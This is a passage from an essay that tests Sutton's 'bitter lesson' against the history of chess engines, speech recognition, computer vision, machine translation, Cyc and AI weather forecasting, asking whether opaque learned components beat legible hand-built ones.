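Stockfish's hand-written evaluation remained competitive for a while. Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, and it became Stockfish's main rival in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Leela won two of the championship's seasons in 2019 and 2020. But Stockfish was still using its hand-written evaluation when it beat Leela in the final that ended in July 2020. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the score as 23 wins to 16, with 61 draws.

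A month later Stockfish's developers added a neural network, called NNUE for "efficiently updatable neural network", as an alternative to the hand-written evaluation. A chess move usually changes only two squares, so the program can update part of the network's calculation and reuse the rest, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. The idea came from shogi programs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the developers trained the network to reproduce the scores that a moderate-depth search had given to millions of positions. Those searches presumably used the hand-written evaluation at that stage, in which case the network was first trained on scores based on human chess knowledge.

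The developers then compared the two evaluations inside the same program. Both scored each position, and the same alpha-beta search used the scores to choose a move. In 60,000 fast games on a single processor thread, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of 93 Elo. In 40,000 slower games on eight threads, it gained 89 Elo. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the network version examined positions at half the speed of the old one. It won because its scores were good enough to make up for less search.

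This is the clearest evidence from chess that a legible part held a system back. The old evaluation added up values for named concepts such as pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces. Silver and colleagues say that its weights came from a mixture of manual and automatic tuning, so Stockfish was already using computation to help set them. The network added the freedom to combine information about the board in ways that nobody had named.

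The comparison still doesn't completely separate the effect of legibility from that of hand-building, because people chose the concepts. A learning algorithm free to invent new concepts that people could understand might have closed some of the gap. Silver and colleagues describe an earlier program, Meep, that combined learning with legible parts. It started from random weights and learned by self-play how much each hand-written feature should count. Meep beat international masters in 13 of 15 games, which shows that this combination can play well but is only weak evidence of how such a program would do against NNUE.

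Stockfish kept its old hand-written evaluation for a time, using the network only in balanced positions. *Stockfish NNUE*, a page from a chess programming wiki, credits this arrangement with a further 20 Elo. The hand-written evaluation was faster, and a rough evaluation is usually enough when one side is far ahead.

Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation in 2023. In a note reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, they wrote that it made up about a quarter of the program's code and was probably the best of its kind. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the program's rating by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo, a loss they expected to shrink in longer games. *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, puts the old evaluation about 250 Elo behind the network by the time it was removed, which means it would score about 19% in a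 match against the network.

The developers stopped working on the hand-written evaluation in 2020 and kept it unchanged while they continued to improve the networks. They had good reasons to put their effort there, but as a result, the growth from about 90 points to 250 doesn't measure how much faster opaque evaluations improve.

### Stockfish and Leela in 2026

Stockfish remains the strongest engine, and Leela is close behind. Chessdom's results show that Stockfish beat Leela in the 2025 final, with 36 wins to 21 and 43 draws, and in the TCEC Cup of January 2026, with seven wins to three and 12 draws. Leela missed the next championship final. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the qualifying scores as 35 points for Stockfish, 34 for a newer engine called Reckless and 31 for Leela. Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 in the final. A contributor to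 the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) pointed out that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the qualifying stage, but another replied that there were too few games for the result to count.

All three engines evaluate positions with neural networks and use an explicit search. Stockfish and Reckless use forms of alpha-beta, so the concern that alpha-beta would pass on a network's worst errors has not proved decisive. Heavy search also remains in use. According to the release notes for Stockfish 18, from January 2026, the engine can examine over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, and its improvements include a "heavily refined search".

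The two lines of development have also borrowed from each other. Stockfish (2026) announced in September that version 19, which is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18, was trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. So Stockfish, which uses alpha-beta search, now gets much of its judgement from a descendant of AlphaZero.

The program also still uses human knowledge of chess. When the developers deleted the old evaluation, they said they had hoped to use it to provide more inputs for the network, but this had not worked out. Yet in version 18 they added inputs that describe which pieces are under threat, and in version 19 they removed some of these as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. People used their knowledge of chess to choose and name these inputs, but there are no names for what the network computes from them.

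### What people can no longer follow

The search procedure has mostly stayed transparent. Anyone can read Stockfish's code and learn how it chooses which positions to examine and how it compares their scores. Leela's search is also a known algorithm, but it is less legible because the network's move probabilities determine which moves it examines. If Leela neglected a move, the only explanation available may be that the network gave that move a low probability. Stockfish's rules for ordering and skipping moves are largely explicit, though many of them depend on scores from its own network.

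The components of the evaluation became opaque. In older versions of Stockfish, a player who disagreed with a score could see how many points came from king safety and how many from pawn structure. NNUE computes the score from a large set of parameters, without that breakdown. Researchers have since found familiar chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network, but they had to study it separately after training.

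The program as a whole had much less legibility to lose, because its search was already too large for anyone to follow. Nobody could have predicted Deep Blue's move by working through 23 billion positions, even if the evaluation had only counted pieces. How easily people could check the output hardly changed. Whichever evaluation led to a move, a person can test it by running another engine for longer, and when few enough pieces remain, tables of solved endgames give the exact result.

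Keeping the evaluation readable also weakened programs much less in chess than in Go. Chess programs with hand-written evaluations were far better than any human before AlphaZero appeared. A user could have had superhuman chess and an itemized score for each position, but the program would have lost to other engines. In Go, no program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board until developers began using neural networks to evaluate positions.

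## Speech, vision and language: how hand-built parts were replaced

Unlike with chess, nobody could give a computer exact rules for spoken English or for what a cat looks like, so engineers wrote down what they could, such as pronunciations, grammars and procedures for detecting edges. Over about forty years, they replaced most of these hand-built parts with learned ones, usually one at a time, and many of the best systems along the way combined the two.

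### The DARPA speech programme

In 1971 a group of scientists proposed a five-year programme to build computers that could understand connected speech, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it. The goals included a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a restricted task and grammar, and a semantic error rate below 10%. A wrong word did not count as a semantic error if the system still understood the request.

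Sutton describes the programme as a competition between methods that used human knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, and newer statistical methods that used hidden Markov models and much more computation. He says the statistical methods won. The people who built the systems give a different account.

Two of the main systems came from Carnegie Mellon University. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes a set of separate programs, including one that classified sounds, one that proposed words and one that checked grammar. They posted their guesses in a shared store called the blackboard, where other programs could build on them. For example, if the sounds in a phrase could be either "till" or "tell" and either "rings" or "brings", the phrase had four possible readings, and the programs for grammar and meaning could help choose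 between them. A scheduler decided which guess to pursue next.

Harpy, the other system, had the same kinds of knowledge but organized them in advance. Its builders wrote a grammar, a diagram of the possible pronunciations of each word, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. A program then took 13 hours to combine these into one network of 15,000 nodes, each labelled with a speech sound. Every route through the network was a permitted sentence. In a toy grammar that Erman and colleagues print, "please help" is followed by "me" or "us", and "please show" is followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something", which makes six routes.

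To recognize a sentence, Harpy worked through the recording one short segment at a time and scored how well each route matched the sounds so far. It dropped any route whose score fell too far behind the best. This method, called beam search, keeps many routes when the scores are close and few when one is clearly ahead. Harpy typically had to check only about 3% of the nodes.

Erman and colleagues give these results for the four systems that reached the end of the programme in 1976. HWIM came from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, and the last system listed came from System Development Corporation (SDC).

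| System | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech | Average number of words the grammar allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | about 85 | 33 or 46 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 | 196 |
| SDC | 76% | 92 | 105 |

The comparison is rough, because HWIM had to choose among six times as many words as Harpy at each point, and Hearsay-II's 9% amounts to two misunderstood sentences out of 22. But Harpy was the only system that clearly met the goals, and it doesn't fit Sutton's description. It did less computation per second of speech than any of its rivals, and its grammar, pronunciations and word-boundary rules were all written by hand.

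Harpy was not a hidden Markov model either. Dragon, which James Baker had demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in 1974, introduced those models to connected speech. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, compared with 69% for Hearsay-II's predecessor, but ran five to ten times slower. Harpy copied Dragon's idea of putting all the knowledge into one network but left out the probabilities of moving from one node to the next. Dragon therefore fits Sutton's description much better than Harpy, the system that won.

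Erman and colleagues suggest three reasons for Harpy's lead over Hearsay-II. Harpy was efficient enough to keep more possibilities open before discarding any, which supports Sutton's view of search. It also had better hand-written rules for word boundaries, and its builders spent more time debugging it. Reddy even presents speech as one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate.

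The winning system was also at least as easy to understand as the losing ones. Its nodes had names, and its search was simpler to follow than Hearsay-II's scheduling.

### Hidden Markov models, which people could partly read

The statistical approach developed mostly outside the programme. IBM had its own speech group, and Erman and colleagues note that the group's goals largely ruled out the strong grammar and task constraints that DARPA's contractors relied on. Frederick Jelinek and his colleagues there estimated probabilities from recordings and text.

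A hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of states that nobody observes directly, such as the sounds a speaker intends. Each state produces something observable, with some randomness, and then either continues or gives way to another state. Suppose a recognizer has to decide between "tell" and "till". Both words begin with the same *t*, so only the vowel and the final *l* matter. The recognizer cuts the recording into short slices and labels each one "e-like", "i-like" or "l-like", but the labels are unreliable:

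| Intended sound | e-like | i-like | l-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* in "tell" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *i* in "till" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| *l* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

After each slice, the vowel either continues or changes to *l*, each with probability 0.5, and *l* then lasts to the end. The recognizer receives an e-like slice, then an i-like one, then an l-like one. The vowel may have lasted one slice or two, so for each word the recognizer calculates the probability of both cases and adds them.

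| Hidden states | "tell" | "till" |
|---|---|---|
| vowel, vowel, *l* | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.036 | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.036 |
| vowel, *l*, *l* | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.024 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.012 |
| Total | 0.060 | 0.048 |

The sounds slightly favour "tell". The recognizer then multiplies each total by how likely the word was in that position anyway:

$$P(\text{words} \mid \text{sound}) \propto P(\text{sound} \mid \text{words}) \times P(\text{words})$$

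If the next word is "Bob", and "tell Bob" is nine times as common as "till Bob" in a large collection of text, the odds in favor of "tell" rise from 5:4 to about 11:1. IBM estimated such odds mainly by counting how often each word followed the two before it. These counts served the same purpose as Harpy's hand-written grammar, and a training algorithm used recordings to set the probabilities in the other tables. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* dates the IBM group's best-known paper on the method to 1983, and Robert Mercer's remark "There is no data like more data" to 1985.

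Hidden Markov models still had named parts, because people chose the list of speech sounds and wrote the dictionary that spelled out each word in those sounds. An engineer who wanted to know why the recognizer had heard "till" could look up how well the vowel had matched and how common the phrase was. Full-sized systems were harder to understand. They split each sound into thousands of variants according to its neighbours and described each variant with overlapping bell curves over dozens of measurements. Nobody could predict what the whole system would do, though that had already been hard with Harpy's 15,000 nodes.

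These were the leading speech recognizers for about three decades. Although they were a defeat for hand-built knowledge, they belong in the middle of any scale from legible to opaque.

### Deep networks in speech recognition

Engineers usually measure transcription by word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong} + \text{missing} + \text{extra}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

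In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft replaced the bell curves with a deep neural network that estimated how likely each state was, given the sound. They kept the rest of the hidden Markov model. On recorded telephone conversations the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, with both versions trained on the same 309 hours of speech. Groups at Toronto, Google and IBM found similar gains, and the four groups published a joint account in 2012.

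This step matters for the prediction because the part the network replaced was already learned. Algorithms had fitted the bell curves to data, and compute had long helped improve them. The network did better because it could combine measurements in ways that a sum of bell curves could not represent efficiently. An engineer can read the centre of a bell curve as a typical example of a sound, but can't read a hidden unit in the network that way. The error rate fell by a third when this less legible learned part replaced a more legible one, and hand-building can't explain the difference. This doesn't show that legibility itself was the handicap, since a different model with readable parts might have done better than bell curves.

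The named states remained in use for some years. In 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional transcribers on the same kind of conversation, with an error rate of about 6%. That system still combined neural networks with a hidden Markov model.

End-to-end systems removed the states too. Baidu's Deep Speech (2014) went directly from a picture of the sound's frequencies to letters, without a pronunciation dictionary or list of speech sounds. Its word error rate was 16% on a test that included harder conversations than Seide's, but it trained on 2,300 hours of speech, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the design helped. Deep Speech also used a separate table of word-sequence probabilities to correct its spelling. OpenAI's Whisper (2022) had no such table and learned from 680,000 hours of audio.

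In this last step, people lost an intermediate result they could inspect. Previously, an engineer could see whether a mistake came from the sounds, the dictionary or the word probabilities. The output is still as easy to check as it was in 1976, because anyone can compare the transcript with the recording.

### Vision: from designed features to AlexNet

Early vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes. By the 2000s, many relied on SIFT, David Lowe's method for finding the same object in different photographs. SIFT picks out distinctive points in an image and divides the area around each into 16 cells. In each cell it measures how strongly brightness changes in eight directions, which gives 128 numbers for each point. Lowe designed the calculation so that these numbers would barely change if someone enlarged or rotated the picture.

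Each of the 128 numbers has an exact meaning. But a program that recognized a thousand kinds of object had to compress many such descriptions into a long list of statistics, and a learning algorithm then gave each statistic a weight. People could explain how each part was calculated, but not why a particular combination meant "leopard". The vision systems that lost were already half learned and hard to follow as a whole.

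In the ImageNet challenge, which began in 2010, programs trained on about 1.2 million labelled examples and were then tested on photographs from 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

| Year | Winning approach | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Designed features, learned classifier | 28.2% |
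| 2011 | Designed features, learned classifier | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network with 8 layers | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Neural network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Neural network with 22 layers | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Neural network with 152 layers | 3.6% |

AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, learned its own features from the pixels. The best program with hand-designed features that year had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. This resembles the plateau that Sutton describes, although two years is a short time to judge by.

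AlexNet, the winning system in 2012, was a convolutional network. In this kind of network, a small filter of perhaps 3 by 3 numbers slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale image would need 50,176 weights, whereas a 3 by 3 filter needs nine. This reduction depends on human knowledge that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. Sutton acknowledges that modern networks use "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but elsewhere in the essay he tells researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space and symmetries, and convolution is one of those ideas.

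Some of AlexNet's parts are readable. Many filters in its first layer respond to edges at particular angles, like the edge detectors that earlier researchers had programmed by hand. The deeper layers have no such obvious interpretation, and most of the loss of legibility occurred there.

Sutton writes that the field has discarded edges and SIFT. That is true of object recognition, but COLMAP, a widely used program for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs, relied on SIFT long after 2012. COLMAP has to match the same physical point across photographs, and SIFT suited that task well.

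### Vision transformers removed most of the convolution

In 2020 researchers at Google tested how much of the built-in knowledge a network still needed. Their vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 square patches and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. At each layer, the network updates each patch using a weighted average of the contents of all the patches. It learns how to compute these weights during training, and nothing in the design requires it to give nearby patches more weight.

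The vision transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone. When trained first on 300 million images, it reached 88.55% accuracy with a single guess, about one point better than the team's best convolutional network, and that first stage took about a quarter as much compute. The assumption built into convolutional networks helped when data were scarce but stopped helping when data were plentiful, as Sutton would expect.

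The evidence that convolution holds a network back is weaker. In 2022 a team from Meta and Berkeley updated an ordinary convolutional network with newer training methods and design details, and it performed about as well as the leading transformers of its size. Much of the transformers' advantage may have come from those improvements. People couldn't read the inner layers of either kind of network, so the switch to transformers caused little loss of legibility.

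### A test on twenty years of vision papers

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to measure the change across computer vision. They took about 200 papers a year from 2005 to 2024 from CVPR, a leading conference in the field, and had three language models score each paper from 0 to 10 on five questions, based on its title and abstract. The questions included how far the paper favoured learning over engineering and how well its method would scale with computation.

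Average scores for learning and scalability rose over the period, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, but scores for search did not show a similar rise. Yousefi and Collins compared each paper's total score, out of 50, with its citation count. In 2015 one extra point was associated with about 15% more citations, and the scores accounted for 17% of the variation in citations. They accounted for 13% in 2016 and 2017, less than 10% in the remaining years, and almost none in 2021.

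The rise in the scores is good evidence that vision researchers gradually changed how they described their work, and that the change continued for years after AlexNet. The evidence for a link with success is much weaker. Citations measure attention rather than accuracy, and a paper may attract them only because its method is fashionable. Yousefi and Collins mention that they had no human ratings to check the models against and that an abstract may misrepresent a paper. The models had presumably also learned which papers became famous. The result for search is hard to interpret because the instructions listed gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, as an example of search.

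None of the study's questions were about legibility. The instructions counted both probabilistic models and deep networks as learning, so a paper on a readable learned model could score as highly as one on an opaque network. The study is therefore relevant to Sutton's claim but doesn't test the prediction about legible designs.

### Machine translation in three stages

The first translation programs used dictionaries and grammar rules. In a 1954 demonstration, IBM and Georgetown University used a 250-word vocabulary and six rules to translate several dozen Russian sentences. Later systems, such as Systran, had large dictionaries and far more rules, and companies and governments used them for decades.

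Around 1990, IBM researchers applied their approach from speech recognition to translation. Their program learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. Suppose it is trained on only two pairs of phrases, *la maison* with "the house" and *la fleur* with "the flower". At first it gives every pairing of words the same probability. But *la* appears both times with "the", so "house" probably belongs to *maison*. After one round of training, the program's estimate that *maison* means "house" is 1/2. After the next it is 4/7, and further rounds push it towards 1.

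Later statistical systems stored whole phrases. They used no hand-written rules, and nobody had written the entries either, but a person could still read the entries and see which one had produced each part of a translation.

To compare systems, researchers often use BLEU, which measures how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with a human one:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \text{length penalty} \times (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

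Here *p*₂, for example, is the share of two-word sequences that match. If the human translation is "the box was in the pen" and the program writes "the box is in the pen", then five of its six words match, three of its five pairs, one of its four triples and none of its three sequences of four. BLEU for that sentence is zero although the translation is nearly perfect, so researchers calculate the score over thousands of sentences.

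BLEU can still mislead when it is used to compare different kinds of translation system. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues found that BLEU scored Systran, a rule-based system, well below statistical systems, while human judges rated it more favourably. Part of the apparent defeat of rule-based translation therefore came from how translations were scored.

The change to neural networks is clearer because researchers tested both kinds of learned system on the same sentences. On a standard English-to-French test from 2014, a phrase-based baseline scored 33.3 and the best phrase-based system scored 37.0. A neural network from Google scored 34.8 that year, between the two. The transformer, which Google introduced in 2017, scored 41.8 after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. The transformer paper's abstract, which Yousefi and Collins reprint, also reports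 28.4 for English to German, more than two points above the previous best.

Google also reported in 2016 that, in human evaluations, its neural system made on average 60% fewer errors than its phrase-based one on simple, isolated sentences. As in speech, both systems were learned, and the less legible one did better. Someone who knows both languages can still check a translation, but when the system gets a phrase wrong, there is no longer a table entry to correct.

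### Cyc, the largest hand-built knowledge base

While translation moved to statistics, Doug Lenat took the opposite approach with Cyc, a project he began in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. Examples in *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) include the fact that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agreed that an AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, and called encoding it in logic a very classic approach.

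*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) shows how Cyc works out whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. It applies the rules that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and that happy people smile. These rules contradict the assumption, so Cyc concludes that the person is smiling. The chain of rules is the explanation, and Cyc can print all of it in stilted English, with the origin of every rule.

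A reader can check Cyc's arguments step by step, which makes them more legible than anything else in the history of language processing. The answers can still be wrong, because most of the rules are true only by default, and Lenat and Marcus concede that long chains can lead to errors. They say Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, all hundred steps would be correct only about 37% of the time.

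Lenat reported in 1995 that writing about a million rules for Cyc had taken a hundred person-years. By 2023 the total was tens of millions of rules and 2,000 person-years. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes the essayist Yuxi Liu, who puts the total at about 30 million rules and the cost at about $200 million. On these figures, Cyc gained 10,000 rules per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 over the whole project. The counts may not be comparable, but they suggest that productivity rose by perhaps half while computing became thousands of times cheaper. Hiring more people didn't help much either, since larger teams generally got less done in total. Cyc's record supports Sutton's argument more directly than the DARPA contest does.

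Cyc also became more complicated as it grew. Its general method for proving things was so slow that the team wrote specialized programs for particular kinds of problems, such as applying the quadratic formula. There were 20 of these programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Around 2013, Lenat switched off the general method after more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. Cyc's rules and arguments were still readable, but its reasoning procedure was no longer simple, and with tens of millions of rules, nobody could foresee everything it would conclude.

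Cyc's performance is harder to judge because outsiders had little evidence to go on. According to Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*, three teams in a 2002 pilot study, one of them from Lenat's company Cycorp, encoded 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus at a cost of $10,000 per page. Their systems answered 30% to 50% of the related exam questions correctly. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies and explain why each one qualified. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to Cyc's aims, suggests that Cyc had little influence partly because it was closed.

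One of Lenat's predictions was tested. In 1995 he compared two sentences. In one, the police arrested the demonstrators because "they" feared violence, and in the other because "they" advocated it. He wrote that statistics could not determine whom "they" refers to. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first program to beat guessing got 57.1% right in 2018, and that a language model called RoBERTa got 90.1% a year later. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, confirms that several language models passed 90% by 2019.

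The models may have exploited weaknesses in the questions, so a high score doesn't prove that they had common sense. But Lenat claimed that statistics would fail on this kind of sentence, and he was wrong. Lack of money doesn't explain why Cyc was overtaken, because training RoBERTa cost a small fraction of $200 million. Cycorp published no score for Cyc on the test, so nobody can compare it directly with the models.

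Lenat and Marcus made a more modest proposal in 2023, which was to combine the two approaches. Logic would check a language model's output, and the language model would flag logical conclusions that don't resemble anything people have written. Their examples of chatbot mistakes are now out of date, but the proposal doesn't depend on them.

### What people still decide

Large language models replaced more hand-built parts than machine translation had. A translation network needed matched pairs of sentences, and other tasks needed their own systems, often with a hand-designed grammar parser. A large language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and the same network can then translate, summarize and answer questions. It has no separate parts for the last of the named intermediate steps, such as parsing a sentence.

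Those steps lasted a long time. In speech, the best systems had states with names from Harpy in 1976 until at least 2016. In translation, people could read the entries of the leading systems until about 2015. In 2005, learned systems with legible parts were beating hand-built ones in both fields. The second premise, that winners were opaque and losers legible, fits the most recent step in each field much better than the earlier ones.

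People still put knowledge into these systems, though mostly in different places than before. Whisper receives sound on a frequency scale that researchers modelled on human hearing. Engineers decide how to cut images into patches and text into pieces, how the layers connect, and what error the training should reduce. They also choose the data. ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that linguists and psychologists at Princeton had compiled by hand, and people labelled the images. Anyone can look up the categories or read the training objective, but these reveal little about how the finished network tells a leopard from a jaguar.

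Researchers disagree about which of these choices the bitter lesson condemns. Vincent Sitzmann, a vision researcher, called 3D models of a scene a hand-crafted representation and expected systems that learn to go directly from perception to action to absorb much of computer vision. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) replies that depth and shape are physical quantities that a scanner, such as a hospital CT machine, can measure, and are therefore raw data. It adds that some models for generating 3D objects train on fewer than a million examples, whereas image generators need billions of pictures, but admits that nobody has properly measured this advantage and that some 3D systems first learn from ordinary images.

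Whether coordinates count as measurements affects a system's legibility as well as its accuracy. A robot that stores a cup's position as three coordinates has a part that people can read and check with a tape measure. If such coordinates count as measurements, a system can keep them and still learn everything else from data.

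## Cases outside Sutton's essay: weather, driving, proteins and ordinary software

Sutton chose his four cases himself, and search or learning won in all of them. Nielsen objects that Sutton ignores much of what computers do, since nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) points out that in Sutton's fields data are easy to collect and success, such as winning at chess, is easy to measure. Many companies, by contrast, can't say what a good decision would have been.

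Weather, driving, proteins and ordinary software differ from one another in ways that Sutton's cases don't, which helps to show what his pattern depends on. Like his cases, they aren't a random sample, so counting wins among them wouldn't show how often the pattern holds.

### Physics-based weather forecasts

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the laws of physics to each. For the eastward wind *u*, the main equation is roughly

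$$\frac{Du}{Dt} = fv - \frac{1}{\rho}\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} + F$$

The left side is the rate at which the wind speed of a parcel of air changes. On the right, *fv* is the effect of the Earth's rotation on the northward wind *v*, the middle term is the push on air from high pressure *p* towards low pressure (*ρ* is the air's density), and *F* stands for friction and other small effects. The program works out the change over a few minutes, updates every box and repeats. A person can understand the procedure and its parts, apart from some tuned formulas for clouds and other things too small for the boxes, but nobody could work through the whole forecast by hand.

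This hand-built system has kept improving as computation became cheaper. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model represent smaller features of a storm, but it takes about eight times the compute, because there are four times as many columns of air and the time steps must be half as long. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, say the US National Hurricane Center's errors in predicting a storm's position one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. Satellites and better methods contributed too, but most of that progress came before the Center first used learned models in real time in 2025. This record offers little support for Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge makes a method less suited to exploiting computation.

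### Google's hurricane model

Physics-based models nevertheless lost their lead in predicting where hurricanes go. *Operational Tropical Cyclone Forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a neural network that predicts a storm's track, strength and size. On storms from 2023 to 2025, it gave forecasters, on average, at least a day more warning than leading operational models did. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) equates this with about a decade of progress at the previous rate.

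The network learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. It produces many forecasts for each storm to show the range of possible outcomes. During training, the program makes two forecasts of each quantity, *x*₁ and *x*₂, compares them with the true value *y*, and tries to reduce

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|x_1 - y| + |x_2 - y|\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1 - x_2|$$

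The first part penalizes error, and the second rewards the two forecasts for differing, so the network learns to spread out its forecasts when the outcome is uncertain.

The model's grid squares are 28 kilometres wide, which Google DeepMind describes as 100 times coarser than in traditional models, presumably by area. Forecasters had thought that predicting a storm's strength required a much finer grid, and Google DeepMind says it is still an open research question how the model predicts strength without one. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns in past storms that are too subtle for a person to extract.

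The Center's figures for 2025 are less dramatic than the Nature paper's. Cangialosi and colleagues report that Google's model slightly outperformed the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it did especially well from 48 to 120 hours. The official forecasts are hard to beat because the forecasters can consult every model, including Google's.

Only preliminary figures exist for 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports Franklin's data for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6. Google's model was up to 30% more accurate than the Center on a storm's position five days ahead, and about level with it on strength. The best forecasts of strength came from HCCA, a method that combines several models according to their past performance and corrects their known biases. The season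 was quiet in the Atlantic and busy in the Pacific, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so the 2026 figures may be less informative about Atlantic storms. Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote the Nature paper, which makes tests by other groups more valuable.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), from the French research institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, reports one such test. It compares FGN, a Google weather model with the same underlying design, with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An ensemble is a set of forecasts that differ slightly from one another. The researchers turned each ensemble into a map of probabilities and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. FGN did better on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could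 compare. On average, its advantage was equivalent to giving the true position about two and a half times as much probability.

FGN also underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference data. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues found the same tendency in learned models generally (*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, 2026). ECMWF's remedy was a second learned model that corrects the first. Lowry says that in tests on 2025 storms, the second model cut the error in storm strength to a third of its previous size. So far the correction applies only to single forecasts, but forecasters rely more on ensembles.

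The underestimates raise the question of whether learned models can predict storms stronger than any in their training data. In an experiment that Chalumeau and colleagues cite, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest storms from a model's training data and found that the model then badly underestimated such storms. Physical equations don't depend on past examples in this way, though the tuned formulas partly do. Still, the learned models do capture some physics. FGN's training scores each quantity separately and doesn't require strong winds to go with low pressure. Yet after allowing for the overall underestimates, Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN's storms reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure in the reference data.

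### What physics still contributes to learned forecasts

Google's FGN contains no equations of motion, but it depends on a system that does. Most of its atmospheric training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced by fitting a physics-based model to observations. FGN's developers then refined it on the starting conditions that ECMWF prepares for its own physics-based forecasts. Researchers are trying to forecast directly from observations, but today's leading learned models would be much harder to build and run without ECMWF's legible, physics-based system.

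NeuralGCM, which Google researchers published in 2024, still uses the equations to move the air around, but a neural network estimates what happens within each column of air, such as cloud formation and rain. The network trains inside the full program, so it learns to work with the equations. With grid boxes about 140 kilometres wide, NeuralGCM's ensemble was about as accurate as ECMWF's for up to 15 days. It could also simulate decades of climate, which purely learned models of the time could not do reliably, but it failed in climates much warmer than today's. In 2025 the Indian government used it and a learned ECMWF model to send monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers.

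So a partly legible model can compete with a fully physics-based one while using much less computation. But for hurricanes, Google put its effort into a model without physics equations, and no published test compares that design with the partly legible one using equal data and compute.

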